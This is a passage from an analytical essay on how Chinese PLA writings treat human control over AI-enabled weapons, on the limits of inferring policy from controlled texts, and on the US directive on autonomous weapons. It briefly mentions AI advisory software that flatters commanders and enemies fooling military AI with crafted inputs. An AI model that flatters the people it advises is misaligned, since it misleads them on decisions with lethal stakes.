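The PLA's official 2011 dictionary, cited in the 2020 paper, is stronger textual evidence for this view than the talk of a singularity. It defined an "AI weapon" (人工智能武器) as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, with no role for a person who approves the attack. But a dictionary definition does not establish which weapons the PLA may use or how, and Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met this one.

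Kania suggests that AI might appeal to the PLA as a way around weak officers. Chinese military writers do complain of the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or cope with surprises. But none of the articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey proposed AI as a remedy. This is only weak evidence against her suggestion, because officers have obvious reasons not to propose in a newspaper that software replace their superiors.

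### Fifty-two articles on intelligent warfare

For their survey, Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched Chinese media for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare". The search covered the period from 18 October 2017, the day Xi told the party congress to speed up intelligentization, to 1 December 2020. It gave them 52 articles from six outlets tied to the party, the government or the PLA, and they coded these by theme. PLA Daily published 69 per cent of the articles, and writers at the Academy of Military Science wrote more than a quarter.

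The sample is a small fraction of what PLA Daily printed about AI in those years, so Pollpeter and Kerrigan show how theorists discuss a concept, not how the newspaper usually covers AI.

Most writers expect people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, but to exert only limited control over machines at the tactical level. Teamwork between people and machines appears in 34 of the 52 articles. Some writers justify keeping a human role by citing Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. Others argue that war is an art as well as a science, or that people are needed to find the weak points in the enemy's machines. A minority think machines will eventually replace people completely because war will become too fast and complex for humans.

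The writers who keep people in command differ widely about what that involves. The table shows four articles from the survey, ordered from the most human control to the least.

| Article | The person's part | The machine's part |
|---|---|---|
| Li Xu, October 2019 | Commanders at all levels decide, start operations and issue orders | Whatever people decide to use it for |
| Dong Wei and Gao Kai, June 2019 | Deploying forces, targeting, assigning missions, defining success | Reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment |
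| Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei, January 2020 | Supplying software and data, setting goals | Carrying out the mission |
| Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen, December 2019 | Little or none during the battle | Coordinating operations, setting the pace, making decisions |

Li Xu calls total autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race", but he concedes that autonomous systems may eventually not need human control. He reserves for people the decision on when and how to use them. Fu and colleagues insist that people will still matter, but the arrangement they describe would let a weapon choose and attack its own targets as long as somebody had written its software and given it a goal. Analysts worry about this loose idea of control.

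The split between a majority and a minority is also less clear than the summary suggests. Pollpeter and Kerrigan do not say how many articles predict that machines will take over. Their footnotes cite six, and they cite five of those six for the opposite view as well, that people remain indispensable. For example, they cite Lu Zhisheng's October 2018 article both for the claim that automated command systems will only support commanders and for the claim that these systems will become fast enough to replace commanders. The disagreement seems to exist within individual articles as much as between authors. An officer can believe that people are irreplaceable today but that machines will take over later, or that machines will take over at lower levels but not at the top.

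The survey also includes a proposal on who should take the blame, a question that the PLA texts discussed earlier leave open. In January 2018 Chen Cong proposed in a social-science newspaper that commanders should answer for decisions when AI merely advises them, and that people should answer for their own errors when they decide together with a machine. But in air defence and similar operations, where the system must decide quickly and people may no longer take part, he would hold the developer liable. Chen's article does not bind the PLA, but if the PLA adopted this rule, an officer who switched a battery to automatic fire would have less reason to fear blame for a mistake, a fear that might otherwise restrain officers.

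### First strikes and the likelihood of war

Some of the writers think that AI favours whoever attacks first. One describes the ability to strike first as an "eternal winning mechanism" that intelligent warfare will strengthen. Wang Ronghui expects autonomous weapons to hide across a wide area, wait in ambush and attack by surprise at a suitable moment, yet he insists in the same article that people will remain in command. He could mean that a person gives the signal to attack, or that a person only places the weapons and leaves the timing to them. The summary of his article does not make clear which he meant.

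Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer that the PLA may seek to strike first with autonomous systems, and that its strategy of "active defence", which allows for first strikes, could encourage this. They found no discussion in their articles of how a first strike might escalate a war. That result seems to depend on their sample, because the PLA Daily article on "autonomy risk", which appeared within the period they covered, did warn of this danger.

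The writers disagree about whether AI makes war more likely. Some think it does, because fighting with cheap robots takes less money and fewer lives, and gives weak countries a chance against strong ones. Others compare the destructive power of AI weapons with that of nuclear weapons, and expect governments to restrain their use. In a PLA Daily article in October 2019, Yuan Yi called for a major power, which he did not name, to be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. The publication of this appeal indicates that the newspaper was not simply preparing its readers for machines that decide for themselves when to fire.

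### Wortzel's two levels

Larry Wortzel, a retired American colonel who served twice as a military attaché in China, argues that Beijing treats nuclear and battlefield decisions differently. In the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2024), he writes that China signals restraint and human control over nuclear weapons, as in Xi's agreement with Biden. But he sees "an aggressive push toward AI-enabled 'kill chains' and autonomous systems" at the operational and tactical levels. He warns that an opponent in a crisis might misjudge whether a person or a machine had ordered a Chinese action.

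The two policies that Wortzel calls contradictory can be consistent, because a government can sensibly keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for its leader and let a battery shoot down missiles by itself. Yuan Yun and colleagues proposed a similar division in 2019, and the writers in the CNA survey mostly allow people less control at the tactical level. This agreement makes the division between levels the best-supported part of the case for machine decisions.

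Wortzel's evidence for an "aggressive" push is weaker. He reports that about a third of the articles in one 2024 issue of *China Military Science* explored kill chains under AI control and analysed how American forces use AI. He also cites a comparative study of unmanned forces in foreign armies by members of a Beijing unit that develops AI command systems. They conclude that combining crewed and uncrewed systems through AI works better than traditional methods. Officers who study foreign kill chains are probably interested in building their own, but Wortzel does not quote any of them on whether a person should approve the shot. He also lists two articles from the same journal on the risks and governance of military AI among his sources.

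The Washington Times (2025) went further, reporting that the writings revealed plans for "extensive, unrestrained robot weapons". Wortzel's article does not make that claim. He told the newspaper by email that the PLA's implementation of AI was "spotty", and that political commissars, who share authority with commanders, might slow decisions that AI is meant to speed up. If he is right, the PLA may be unable to use the speed its theorists want. Or it could respond by letting machines act without either officer's approval, although he does not predict this.

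### Supervision, and what ethics is for

China's diplomats also use "human control" in a sense that leaves machines considerable freedom. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, judges that China's position at the UN is closer to supervision "on the loop" than to a requirement that a person approve each targeting decision. In his view, this allows Beijing to voice humanitarian principles while developing autonomous weapons under supervision. The wording of China's 2022 proposal supports his reading.

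Mako's evidence comes from statements to other governments, so it does not show what PLA officers mean by the phrase. It does show that the diplomats have not promised more than the theorists would accept. Supervision is also stricter than the idea of control in some PLA articles, because a supervisor must be able to stop the weapon, which someone who only sets its goals or studies the damage afterwards cannot do.

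*The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022) gives some reason to doubt that Chinese officers have moral objections to machines that kill which would hold once autonomy became useful. Metcalf explains that the PLA treats military ethics as a political matter under the party's guidance. PLA writers stress how ethics serves political goals and military strength, and seldom discuss ethics for its own sake. On that basis, an officer would have no ethical ground to resist a weapon that the party approved and that helped the PLA win.

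Metcalf's findings on AI are more mixed. He found only a handful of PLA sources with some authority, and none of them mentioned party considerations. They discussed problems familiar to any army, such as who is responsible for a mistake. In March 2021, PLA Daily printed two opposing views side by side. Liang expected unmanned systems to conduct nearly all combat, with very few human casualties. Hong replied that people must control the "right to fire", citing the law of war and civilian deaths from American drone strikes, not loyalty to the party. The newspaper left the question open and encouraged readers to work on it.

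Metcalf concludes that the PLA has yet to choose between autonomy and control. He expects it to avoid fully autonomous systems in the near term, but to adopt them if it can reconcile them with the party's demand for absolute control. This is a prediction about motives, not a finding from the texts. Hong's article shows that an officer can defend human control in PLA Daily on moral and legal grounds, whatever purpose the party assigns to ethics.

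### From forecast to instruction

Much of the case for this view depends on reading forecasts as plans. A theorist who writes that machines will outpace commanders may welcome this, fear it or simply expect it. The PLA Daily article on human-on-the-loop command was such a forecast.

In China, though, an official forecast can lead to doctrine. Michael Dahm recalls in War on the Rocks that the 2002 defence white paper described war as developing towards "informationization". Chinese military writers then debated what this meant, and their debate eventually formed the basis of PLA theory and doctrine on informationization. Dahm sees a close parallel in the 2019 white paper's forecast about intelligentized warfare.

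The precedent and Xi's order to speed up intelligentization both support the expectation that the PLA will build its future doctrine around AI. But we cannot infer from the precedent what role that doctrine will give humans. The 2002 and 2019 forecasts came from the government and described the general character of war, while the prediction that humans will no longer take part in decisions comes from individual officers.

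Chinese military thought also includes the saying "technology determines tactics". Kania thought in 2017 that this idea might make the PLA more willing to experiment with AI. But Wang and Zuo, two authors in the CNA survey, quote the same saying and add that technology works only through human initiative. They regard human control of AI as the core of intelligent operations.

It is just as uncertain whether the theorists speak for the PLA. Bassler and Noon (2021), of the American think tank CSBA, wrote that the PLA had adopted neither a definition of intelligentization nor a formal plan for it, and that the theorists' writings were not authoritative. Pollpeter and Kerrigan similarly infer from the disagreements in their sample that the PLA had reached no official understanding. Analysts who believe China means to keep commanders in charge face the same difficulty, since they too rely on PLA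 Daily. If they treat statements in the newspaper affirming the commander's authority as official, they cannot fairly dismiss predictions there that machines will replace him as private opinion.

Metcalf writes that PLA researchers often avoid recommending policy, which is the party's prerogative, and instead summarise foreign work that makes their point. An article about American kill chains may therefore be an indirect recommendation to copy them, as Wortzel seems to assume. But an article about Western worries over accountability could equally be an indirect recommendation for restraint. Scientists at the National University of Defense Technology who studied the ethics of autonomous weapons cited only foreign publications, and concluded that the best weapon system at present combines people and machines.

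### American versions of the same forecast

PLA authors took much of their vocabulary from the United States, including the OODA loop and the labels for a human in, on or out of the loop. They have studied Deep Green, a Pentagon research program meant to predict how a battle would develop and help commanders compare options. "Mosaic warfare", in which AI directs many scattered sensors and weapons at once, also comes from the Pentagon's research agency. Kania acknowledged in 2017 that American officers made similar projections about AI in command and unmanned weapons.

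American commanders also praise speed. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that cheap autonomous platforms and AI would "accelerate the ability to sense and make sense of the environment", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. He was describing how forces gather and interpret information, not who decides to fire. Many of the Chinese passages about speed are also limited to gathering and interpreting information. An analyst who takes praise of this kind as proof that the PLA will remove people from decisions would have to conclude the same about the Pentagon.

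In 2017 Kania saw one difference in emphasis. American planners spoke of "centaur" teams that combine human intuition with machine speed, while some PLA thinkers were already looking ahead to a time when people could no longer keep up. About two-thirds of the articles in the CNA survey discuss teams of people and machines, which makes that difference look smaller.

### Texts since 2024

Most of the enthusiastic passages date from 2016 to 2020, soon after AlphaGo's victory and Xi's order. More recent articles often sound more cautious. In December 2024 PLA Daily argued that AI cannot replace human decisions, in January 2025 Rong and Hu left firing authority an open question, and in June 2026 the newspaper warned about flattering software. Several years of working with the technology may have made its advocates more cautious. Lee reports in *Overtaking on the Curve?* that most Chinese analysts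 seem to think the PLA remains far from any revolutionary use of AI.

But the caution dates back to at least 2019, when Li Xu called total autonomy a disaster, and most writers in the CNA survey already wanted people to stay in command. Enthusiasm for automation has also continued. Wortzel's articles on kill chains date from 2024, and in August 2026 Major General Zhu called for AI to automate decisions in real time. The recent warnings mostly concern AI that advises commanders, whereas the argument from speed is strongest for weapons that must react within seconds. An officer could therefore accept the warnings about flattering chatbots and still want an air-defence battery to fire by itself.

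A handful of articles on each side are too few to show whether opinion in the PLA has shifted. To find out, a researcher would have to search the same outlets for the same two terms from 2024 onwards and count how many authors still expect machines to take over, and at which level of command.

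## The view that published writing cannot settle what the policy is

Sceptics object to both of the previous readings that even a complete count of what PLA authors expect would not show what the Central Military Commission has ordered. They can accept that many authors are sincere and still hold that the newspapers and journals would look much the same whether or not China had a binding rule on human control. Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, made the general point in The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* in 2019, writing that to be highly confident about Beijing's strategic goals, one would have to be a fly on the wall in the leadership's compound.

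The commission controls both the rules and their secrecy. Under China's 2025 regulation on classifying state secrets (国家秘密定密管理规定), the national secrecy administration decides what counts as secret in most fields, alone or with the ministries concerned, but the commission decides for military matters. It would have good reason to hide a rule on automatic fire, however strict the rule was. An enemy who knew that a battery switches to automatic fire against more than ten missiles could trigger the switch with cheap decoys.

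Officials also control what others publish. In February 2025, ten bodies, including the commission's Political Work Department, issued 30 articles of rules on online military information, as Jiang Chenglong (2025) reported in *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled*. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the rules forbid classified or sensitive military information and require platforms to publish only content from approved sources. Hope (2025), in *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead*, lists recent leaks among the possible motives. Wen, a PLA watcher in Taipei, told CNN (2025) that the PLA's official outlets remain among the most prolific military media in the world, but the volume of approved articles does not make up for what the rules keep out of print.

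The principle that commanders decide is also safe to publish. It reveals no capability, and it names no action, rank or time limit, so nobody could show that an officer had broken it. A commission that required human approval for every strike would publish it because it was true, but one that planned to let batteries fire by themselves could publish it too, because it reassures foreigners and pleases officers without preventing anything.

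### What a pledge is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how little a pledge of human control should change a reader's mind. Suppose he thinks it 50 per cent likely that the PLA has a binding rule requiring a person to approve lethal attacks. He also thinks the PLA would be 95 per cent likely to pledge human control if it had the rule and 80 per cent likely if it did not. Of 200 such armies, 100 would have the rule, and 95 of those would make the pledge, as would 80 of the other 100. So 95 of the 175 armies that made the pledge would have the rule, and the pledge should raise his estimate from 50 to about 54 per cent.

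A published approval procedure would be much stronger evidence than a pledge, because an army without the rule would rarely write and publish such a procedure. If 50 of the armies with the rule published one and only 10 of the others did, the reader's belief that an army has the rule should rise to 50 in 60, or about 83 per cent. The size of the change depends on how much more likely an army with the rule is to publish the text than an army without it. That ratio is about 1.2 to one for the pledge and five to one for the procedure.

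| What the reader sees (all figures invented) | Probability if there is a binding rule | Probability if there is none | Belief in the rule, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge of human control | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| A published approval procedure | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| No published procedure | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| No published procedure, from an army that hides nearly all its rules | 95% | 99% | 49% |
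| The army stops making the pledge | 5% | 20% | 20% |

The lack of a published procedure is reason to suspect that a fairly open army has no rule, but it reveals almost nothing about a very secretive one. The PLA is much closer to the secretive kind, so a critic who takes the missing procedure as proof that no rule exists makes the same kind of mistake as someone who takes the pledge as proof that one does.

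Repeating a pledge adds less evidence than it seems to. Ten pledges would raise a reader's confidence that the army has the rule to about 85 per cent if each were independent evidence. But the affirmations of command authority that Lim counted in PLA Daily come from one newspaper under one commission, and a single editorial policy could account for all of them. Once the reader knows that policy, another such article adds little. If the newspaper stopped affirming the principle, however, the reader should become much less confident, because an army that had the rule would have little reason to stop mentioning it.

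The argument depends heavily on the figure of 80 per cent, the chance that the commission would print the pledge even if it intended the opposite. Those who believe that China means to keep commanders in charge would put it lower, because the pledge would confuse officers who were meant to trust automatic fire. At 40 per cent, the pledge would raise the reader's belief in that view to about 70 per cent. Sceptics reply that the principle is too vague to confuse anyone. The two sides thus disagree less about the texts than about this probability, which no published text gives.

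### Ways to misread a Chinese text

The example assumes that the reader has understood the pledge correctly, but foreign analysts often misread Chinese military writing before they calculate anything.

Readers can overestimate an author's importance because he is an officer. Wuthnow warns that a provocative remark by an officer in a state television debate does not mean that escalation is imminent, and that outsiders struggle to tell well-informed experts from merely prolific ones. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) cites Major General Zeng Haiqing, who wrote that intelligent combat systems make "instant kills" possible, as an example of high-ranking PLA opinion. But Zeng serves in the Henan Provincial Military District, and such districts mainly handle recruitment, the militia and mobilisation, so his article is poor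 evidence of what a missile brigade may do.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that many PLA "decisionmakers" are starting to see the difficulties of using AI, although much of their evidence comes from researchers writing in technical journals. They acknowledge that these journals may not reflect how the PLA operates, and that they themselves cannot accurately assess each article's relative importance. Eight of the 59 articles that Bresnick read closely did not even give the author's affiliation.

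Translation can change what a text is about. 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI, which is ordinary software with many uses. In October 2025, Matthew Johnson argued in a piece for the Jamestown Foundation that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. He relied heavily on policy documents that use the Chinese term, and much of what he cited fits general-purpose AI better. An officer preparing for AGI has to ask whether people could control it at all, but one preparing for general-purpose AI may be thinking of software that keeps maintenance records.

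Rong and Hu avoided the problem in their January 2025 PLA Daily article by using the English letters "AGI" after the first mention. The editor's afterword on the same page went back to the Chinese term, so a translator has to decide whether the term means the same thing there.

Even specialists can misread Chinese grammar. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the English version of the 2019 defence white paper, in which war is evolving "towards informationized warfare", with the Chinese, which he translates as describing an evolution within informationized warfare. But the phrase he quotes, 向信息化战争演变, ordinarily means "evolve towards informationized war", as in the official English. The contrast seems to come from his translation. He has other evidence that PLA authors see intelligentized warfare as growing out of the earlier stage,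 so his broader conclusion may well be right.

PLA authors borrow American vocabulary, so it can be hard to tell whose ideas a text contains. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese journal articles from 1988 to 2022, found that 90 mentioned the United States and that its name appeared more often than those of all other countries combined. An American who finds "human out of the loop" in such an article may be reading a summary of a Pentagon debate. The borrowing is deliberate. Mike Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, recalled in ChinaTalk's *China's Nuclear Shadow* that a Chinese conference guest had told him, "We read all of your things."

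Striking passages attract more attention than typical ones. Some authors in the same 140 articles expect wars in which "machines automatically kill human", while Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI and "maximized imagination" could damage the PLA's modernisation. Their caution is no more representative than the predictions of killing machines. It was rare in the sample, and most authors urged China to embrace AI quickly.

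Bresnick's study gives a different impression because many of the experts he covers distrust military AI. But he chose his 59 articles from a set of 130 because they discussed obstacles, while the other study included every article with "intelligent" and "military" in its title. This probably explains much of the difference in tone. An analyst who cited only one of the studies could make Chinese experts look either reckless or prudent while quoting them accurately.

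Other texts are meant partly or mainly for foreigners. Wuthnow cites Xi's pledge in 2015 that China would not militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, which satellite images soon disproved. That doesn't make China's other assurances false, but it means a promise from the top leader is not enough on its own to show what the policy is. A promise of human control would also be harder to check, because a satellite can photograph a missile launcher on a reef but not the setting that determines whether the launcher waits for its operator.

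### Shrinking access

Foreign researchers can also read less than they used to. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), China's largest academic database, holds more than 90 per cent of the country's scholarly publications, according to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). On 1 April 2023, it stopped foreign users from downloading theses, conference papers, patents and statistics. *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) linked this to new oversight requirements from China's internet regulator. The suspension did not cover journal articles, though copyright disputes had already limited access to some. Bresnick had collected his sample on 30 March, two days before the change.

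The restrictions may have been partly a response to foreign analysts' success. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data* relays a Wall Street Journal report that studies by American think tanks, CSET among them, had alarmed Beijing. If the report is right, researchers who learn something important from an open source risk losing access to that source. The sources that remain open may increasingly be those Beijing does not mind foreigners reading.

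Wang and colleagues found that many of the journals they reviewed had no full text online, so they sometimes had to rely on abstracts or summaries. This seriously limits a study of human control, because the abstract of a paper on assigning targets to drones might give the algorithm's speed but omit the step where an operator confirms the result.

Fieldwork has also become harder. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) quotes Loeb, who considers this a bigger problem than the database because online research can never match research on the ground. A visiting scholar might ask Zhao Xiangang or Lü Cong which "key events" they want a commander to confirm, while a reader of their article can only guess.

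### What silence means

If Chinese texts omit a topic, analysts have to decide what the omission means. Lim examines one such omission. Officers who have watched Xi's purges remove their superiors have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and decision-support systems that use their reports will repeat the exaggerations. Lim searched PLA Daily for any article that linked the purges to this problem.

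The term 数据造假 (data fabrication) appeared in the newspaper six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year, and well over a hundred pieces discuss AI and data integrity together. Lim tried several combinations of search terms but found no article that linked the pressure of the purges to the data that military AI would use.

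Lim offers two readings. On the weaker one, officers may understand the problem but be unable to publish the point, because they would have to blame a campaign led by the chairman of the commission that owns the newspaper. On the stronger one, the institution has not recognised the problem. Lim says that open sources cannot settle which is true, and he does not rely on the stronger reading.

Lim adds that an army cannot deal with a problem that it cannot name in its published discussions, but this goes too far. By his own account, the commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025. The commission can therefore act by order on at least part of the problem without a public debate, and it may say more in classified documents.

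Neither of his readings fits the missing approval rules well. A rule on when an air-defence crew may use automatic fire would not embarrass Xi the way criticism of his purges would. PLA authors have also recognised the issue, since Rong and Hu asked in print whether an army could give AGI the authority to fire. More likely, a rule exists and is classified, or the commission has not yet decided, and the published record would look the same in both cases.

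Wang and colleagues also found little PLA writing about escalation, uncontrolled AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction in publications from January 2024 to July 2025. PLA authors may be uninterested in these dangers, fail to appreciate them, discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or leave them to civilian experts. Wang and colleagues found no articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", and suggest that the PLA may take such reliability for granted. Officers might likewise regard some approval procedures as too routine to discuss.

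Sometimes a topic is missing because of the sources a study chose. The 16 journals in the RAND study include *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*. An engineer who writes there about how drones divide up targets has little reason to discuss how wars escalate. The study also covered news media, including PLA Daily, but Takagi had found warnings about unintended first strikes in the newspaper's theory articles from 2023, the year before the study's period began. The absence of a topic from one 19-month sample is therefore weak evidence that the PLA overlooks it.

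### When controlled writing is still evidence

Ryan Fedasiuk tried to avoid the "cheap talk" problem in *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, his 2020 study for CSET. He considered high-level plans poor indicators of how AI develops in practice, so he examined 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. He assessed each article in the same way, for the effects its author expected AI to have on military capabilities and on strategic stability, meaning how far rival powers can avoid war and feel no pressure to strike first.

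Reading a fixed set of articles in the same way makes it harder to build a case from one memorable quotation, and it shows whether an opinion is common. This method also produced results that few readers of official speeches would have predicted. The writers expected AI to help militaries detect and strike targets better, but also to undermine strategic stability, most often because it could cause miscalculation or escalation. They worried that an enemy could fool AI systems with specially designed inputs. They also tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections.

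The authors complained that the PLA lacked data, computing power and technically trained personnel. Such complaints are more informative than a pledge of human control because they are less comfortable to publish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a journal would print a complaint with 20 per cent probability if the weakness were real and 2 per cent if it were not. Seeing the complaint in print would then raise a reader's belief that the weakness was real from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

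But an unflattering statement is good evidence only if its author had no reason to make it other than believing it. Engineers want money, and the writers Fedasiuk studied often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to invest more. If that motive raised the second figure to 10 per cent, belief would reach only 67 per cent.

Bresnick makes a similar argument about risk and audience in his follow-up study. Criticizing the PLA can damage a career, so he treats an author's recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the PLA lacks it. He also thinks authors who write mainly for other Chinese experts are unlikely to misrepresent the technology deliberately, though they may leave things out.

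The PLA also has to communicate with its own people, as the interviewer Jordan Schneider observed on ChinaTalk, though it doesn't have to communicate with foreign scholars. It has to explain new ideas to a very large number of officers, and keeping all of that secret would be impractical. Firing procedures can be kept secret because only the crews and their superiors need them, and the PLA can give them all a classified manual. Open writing should therefore be a better guide to how the PLA thinks about AI than to what it orders a particular crew to do.

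Disagreement in a controlled newspaper is also evidence about policy. Dahm describes debate within the PLA as robust and often contrarian. Editors enforcing a settled line in 2019 would probably not have printed both Li Minghai's forecast of strategic decisions made without people and Wang Ronghui's opposite view. However, the PLA may already have had a secret rule for particular weapons.

None of Fedasiuk's main findings concerns who must approve a strike. Careful sampling can correct for selective quotation, but it cannot recover an unpublished rule. Wuthnow proposes comparing what China says with what it builds and does. He points to John Costello and Joe McReynolds, who worked out the structure of the PLA's Strategic Support Force from online material such as bidding and tender documents. A tender is stronger evidence than a slogan because a supplier has to build what it specifies. If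 the PLA ordered a fire-control system that could not launch until an operator confirmed the target, we would learn more about human control from the specification than from another year of newspaper articles calling the commander irreplaceable.

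## How the Chinese record compares with American and allied doctrine

Other armed forces also keep many of their rules secret, so the gaps in the Chinese record mean little until we know what comparable countries publish. The United States has had a public policy on autonomy in weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defence Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Britain, NATO and Japan have since published their own rules or principles.

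Compared with the United States and its allies, China reveals unusually little about how it decides whether to build and field an autonomous weapon. It also says nothing about when a crew may let such a weapon fire by itself, but that is less unusual, because the American directive leaves that question to other rules, many of them secret.

### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (25 January 2023) requires weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The same words appear in the original version of the directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) described the phrase as a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

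Neither edition defines "appropriate". A single standard would be hard to write, since firing a gun at incoming rockets requires less deliberation per shot than firing a missile into a city. But the vagueness also leaves the Pentagon to judge its own compliance. The Arms Control Association observed that the 2023 edition again did not clarify the phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity.

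The directive's definitions show why it doesn't require a human in the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, so a human is in the loop for the choice of target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A human is on the loop if the autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised", meaning that someone can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and out of the loop if it is unsupervised.

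The Department of Defense permits all three kinds, though most autonomous weapons need special approval. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

People may also exercise their judgement well before a weapon fires. Officials who review a new weapon check that people can exercise judgement when they plan for and use it as its designers intend. A commander who decides where to send a weapon, how long it operates and what it may attack could meet that test without seeing any of its targets. Some PLA authors define human control almost as loosely.

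The Department of Defense adds requirements that these Chinese papers do not. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from an operator. This rule partly covers the case of a drone that has lost its radio link, which may not search for targets outside its assigned area but may go on attacking inside it. The weapon's controls must also show which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off.

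### Who signs, and which weapons skip the review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

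At the first stage, the officials check the weapon's limits on time and area, its risk to anyone who is not a target, the plans for testing it, and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they check that crews have shown they can use the controls, that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that somebody will monitor it in service. If the military makes a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment, it needs a new review. The PLA Daily article on sycophantic AI, by contrast, proposed tests before deployment but did not require new ones after an update.

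Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against equipment such as missiles, when an attack is very fast or very large.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

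The air-defence battery from the earlier example falls under the second exception because it protects an airfield with people on it, its targets are missiles, and its operator can halt it. An American crew could therefore have a battery that fires by itself without review by the senior officials, although the ordinary rules on testing and legal review would still apply. In 2019 Yuan Yun and his colleagues recommended much the same delegation in PLA Daily. Their proposal, one of the more permissive Chinese ones, resembles a policy that the United States had already published, although the American exception requires a supervisor.

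The 40-drone swarm would get different treatment because it attacks instead of defending and its software looks for any armoured vehicle in an area. The Department of Defense does not count a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, as a "specific target group", so the swarm is autonomous and needs both reviews. If an operator sent the same drones against one chosen tank formation, the swarm could count as semi-autonomous. Under China's proposal at the UN, the operator's power to recall the swarm keeps it outside the banned category. The American category is much wider, but it requires weapons in it to be reviewed rather than banning them.

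The exceptions leave room for judgement because they depend on how the military intends to use a weapon. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons capable of running autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones purely as a matter of policy. The directive forbids regional commanders to use these weapons outside the exempted roles without approval, but that restriction depends on the commanders obeying it.

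In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior review. Any of the four officials who take part in it can request the waiver. The Department of Defense doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. Its separate testing rules would still apply. A war over Taiwan would almost certainly qualify, so the deputy secretary might waive the review just when the pressure to field new weapons was greatest.

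The directive also excludes mines, cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, so it does not cover decision-support software, even when that software recommends whom to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the software-driven kill chain should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

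The directive is not much clearer about blame than the Chinese texts are. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. But it would not settle how to divide the blame if the battery shot down an airliner.

### The directive's status in late 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09. He must then review the directive every year. CSIS notes that it had never had a fixed revision cycle.

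The White House wants to speed up military adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." It also wants the updated directive to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. These aims could conflict over the senior review, which is both a barrier to deployment and the main way the chain of command controls new weapons.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned the deadline in a letter to the Pentagon that June, doubted that officials had properly analysed the risks to American troops, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, so that an ally would restrict American access to its bases or airspace.

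According to Tan, the update was still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. The 2023 edition is therefore the best guide to American policy, but a newer text may have replaced it by the end of the year.

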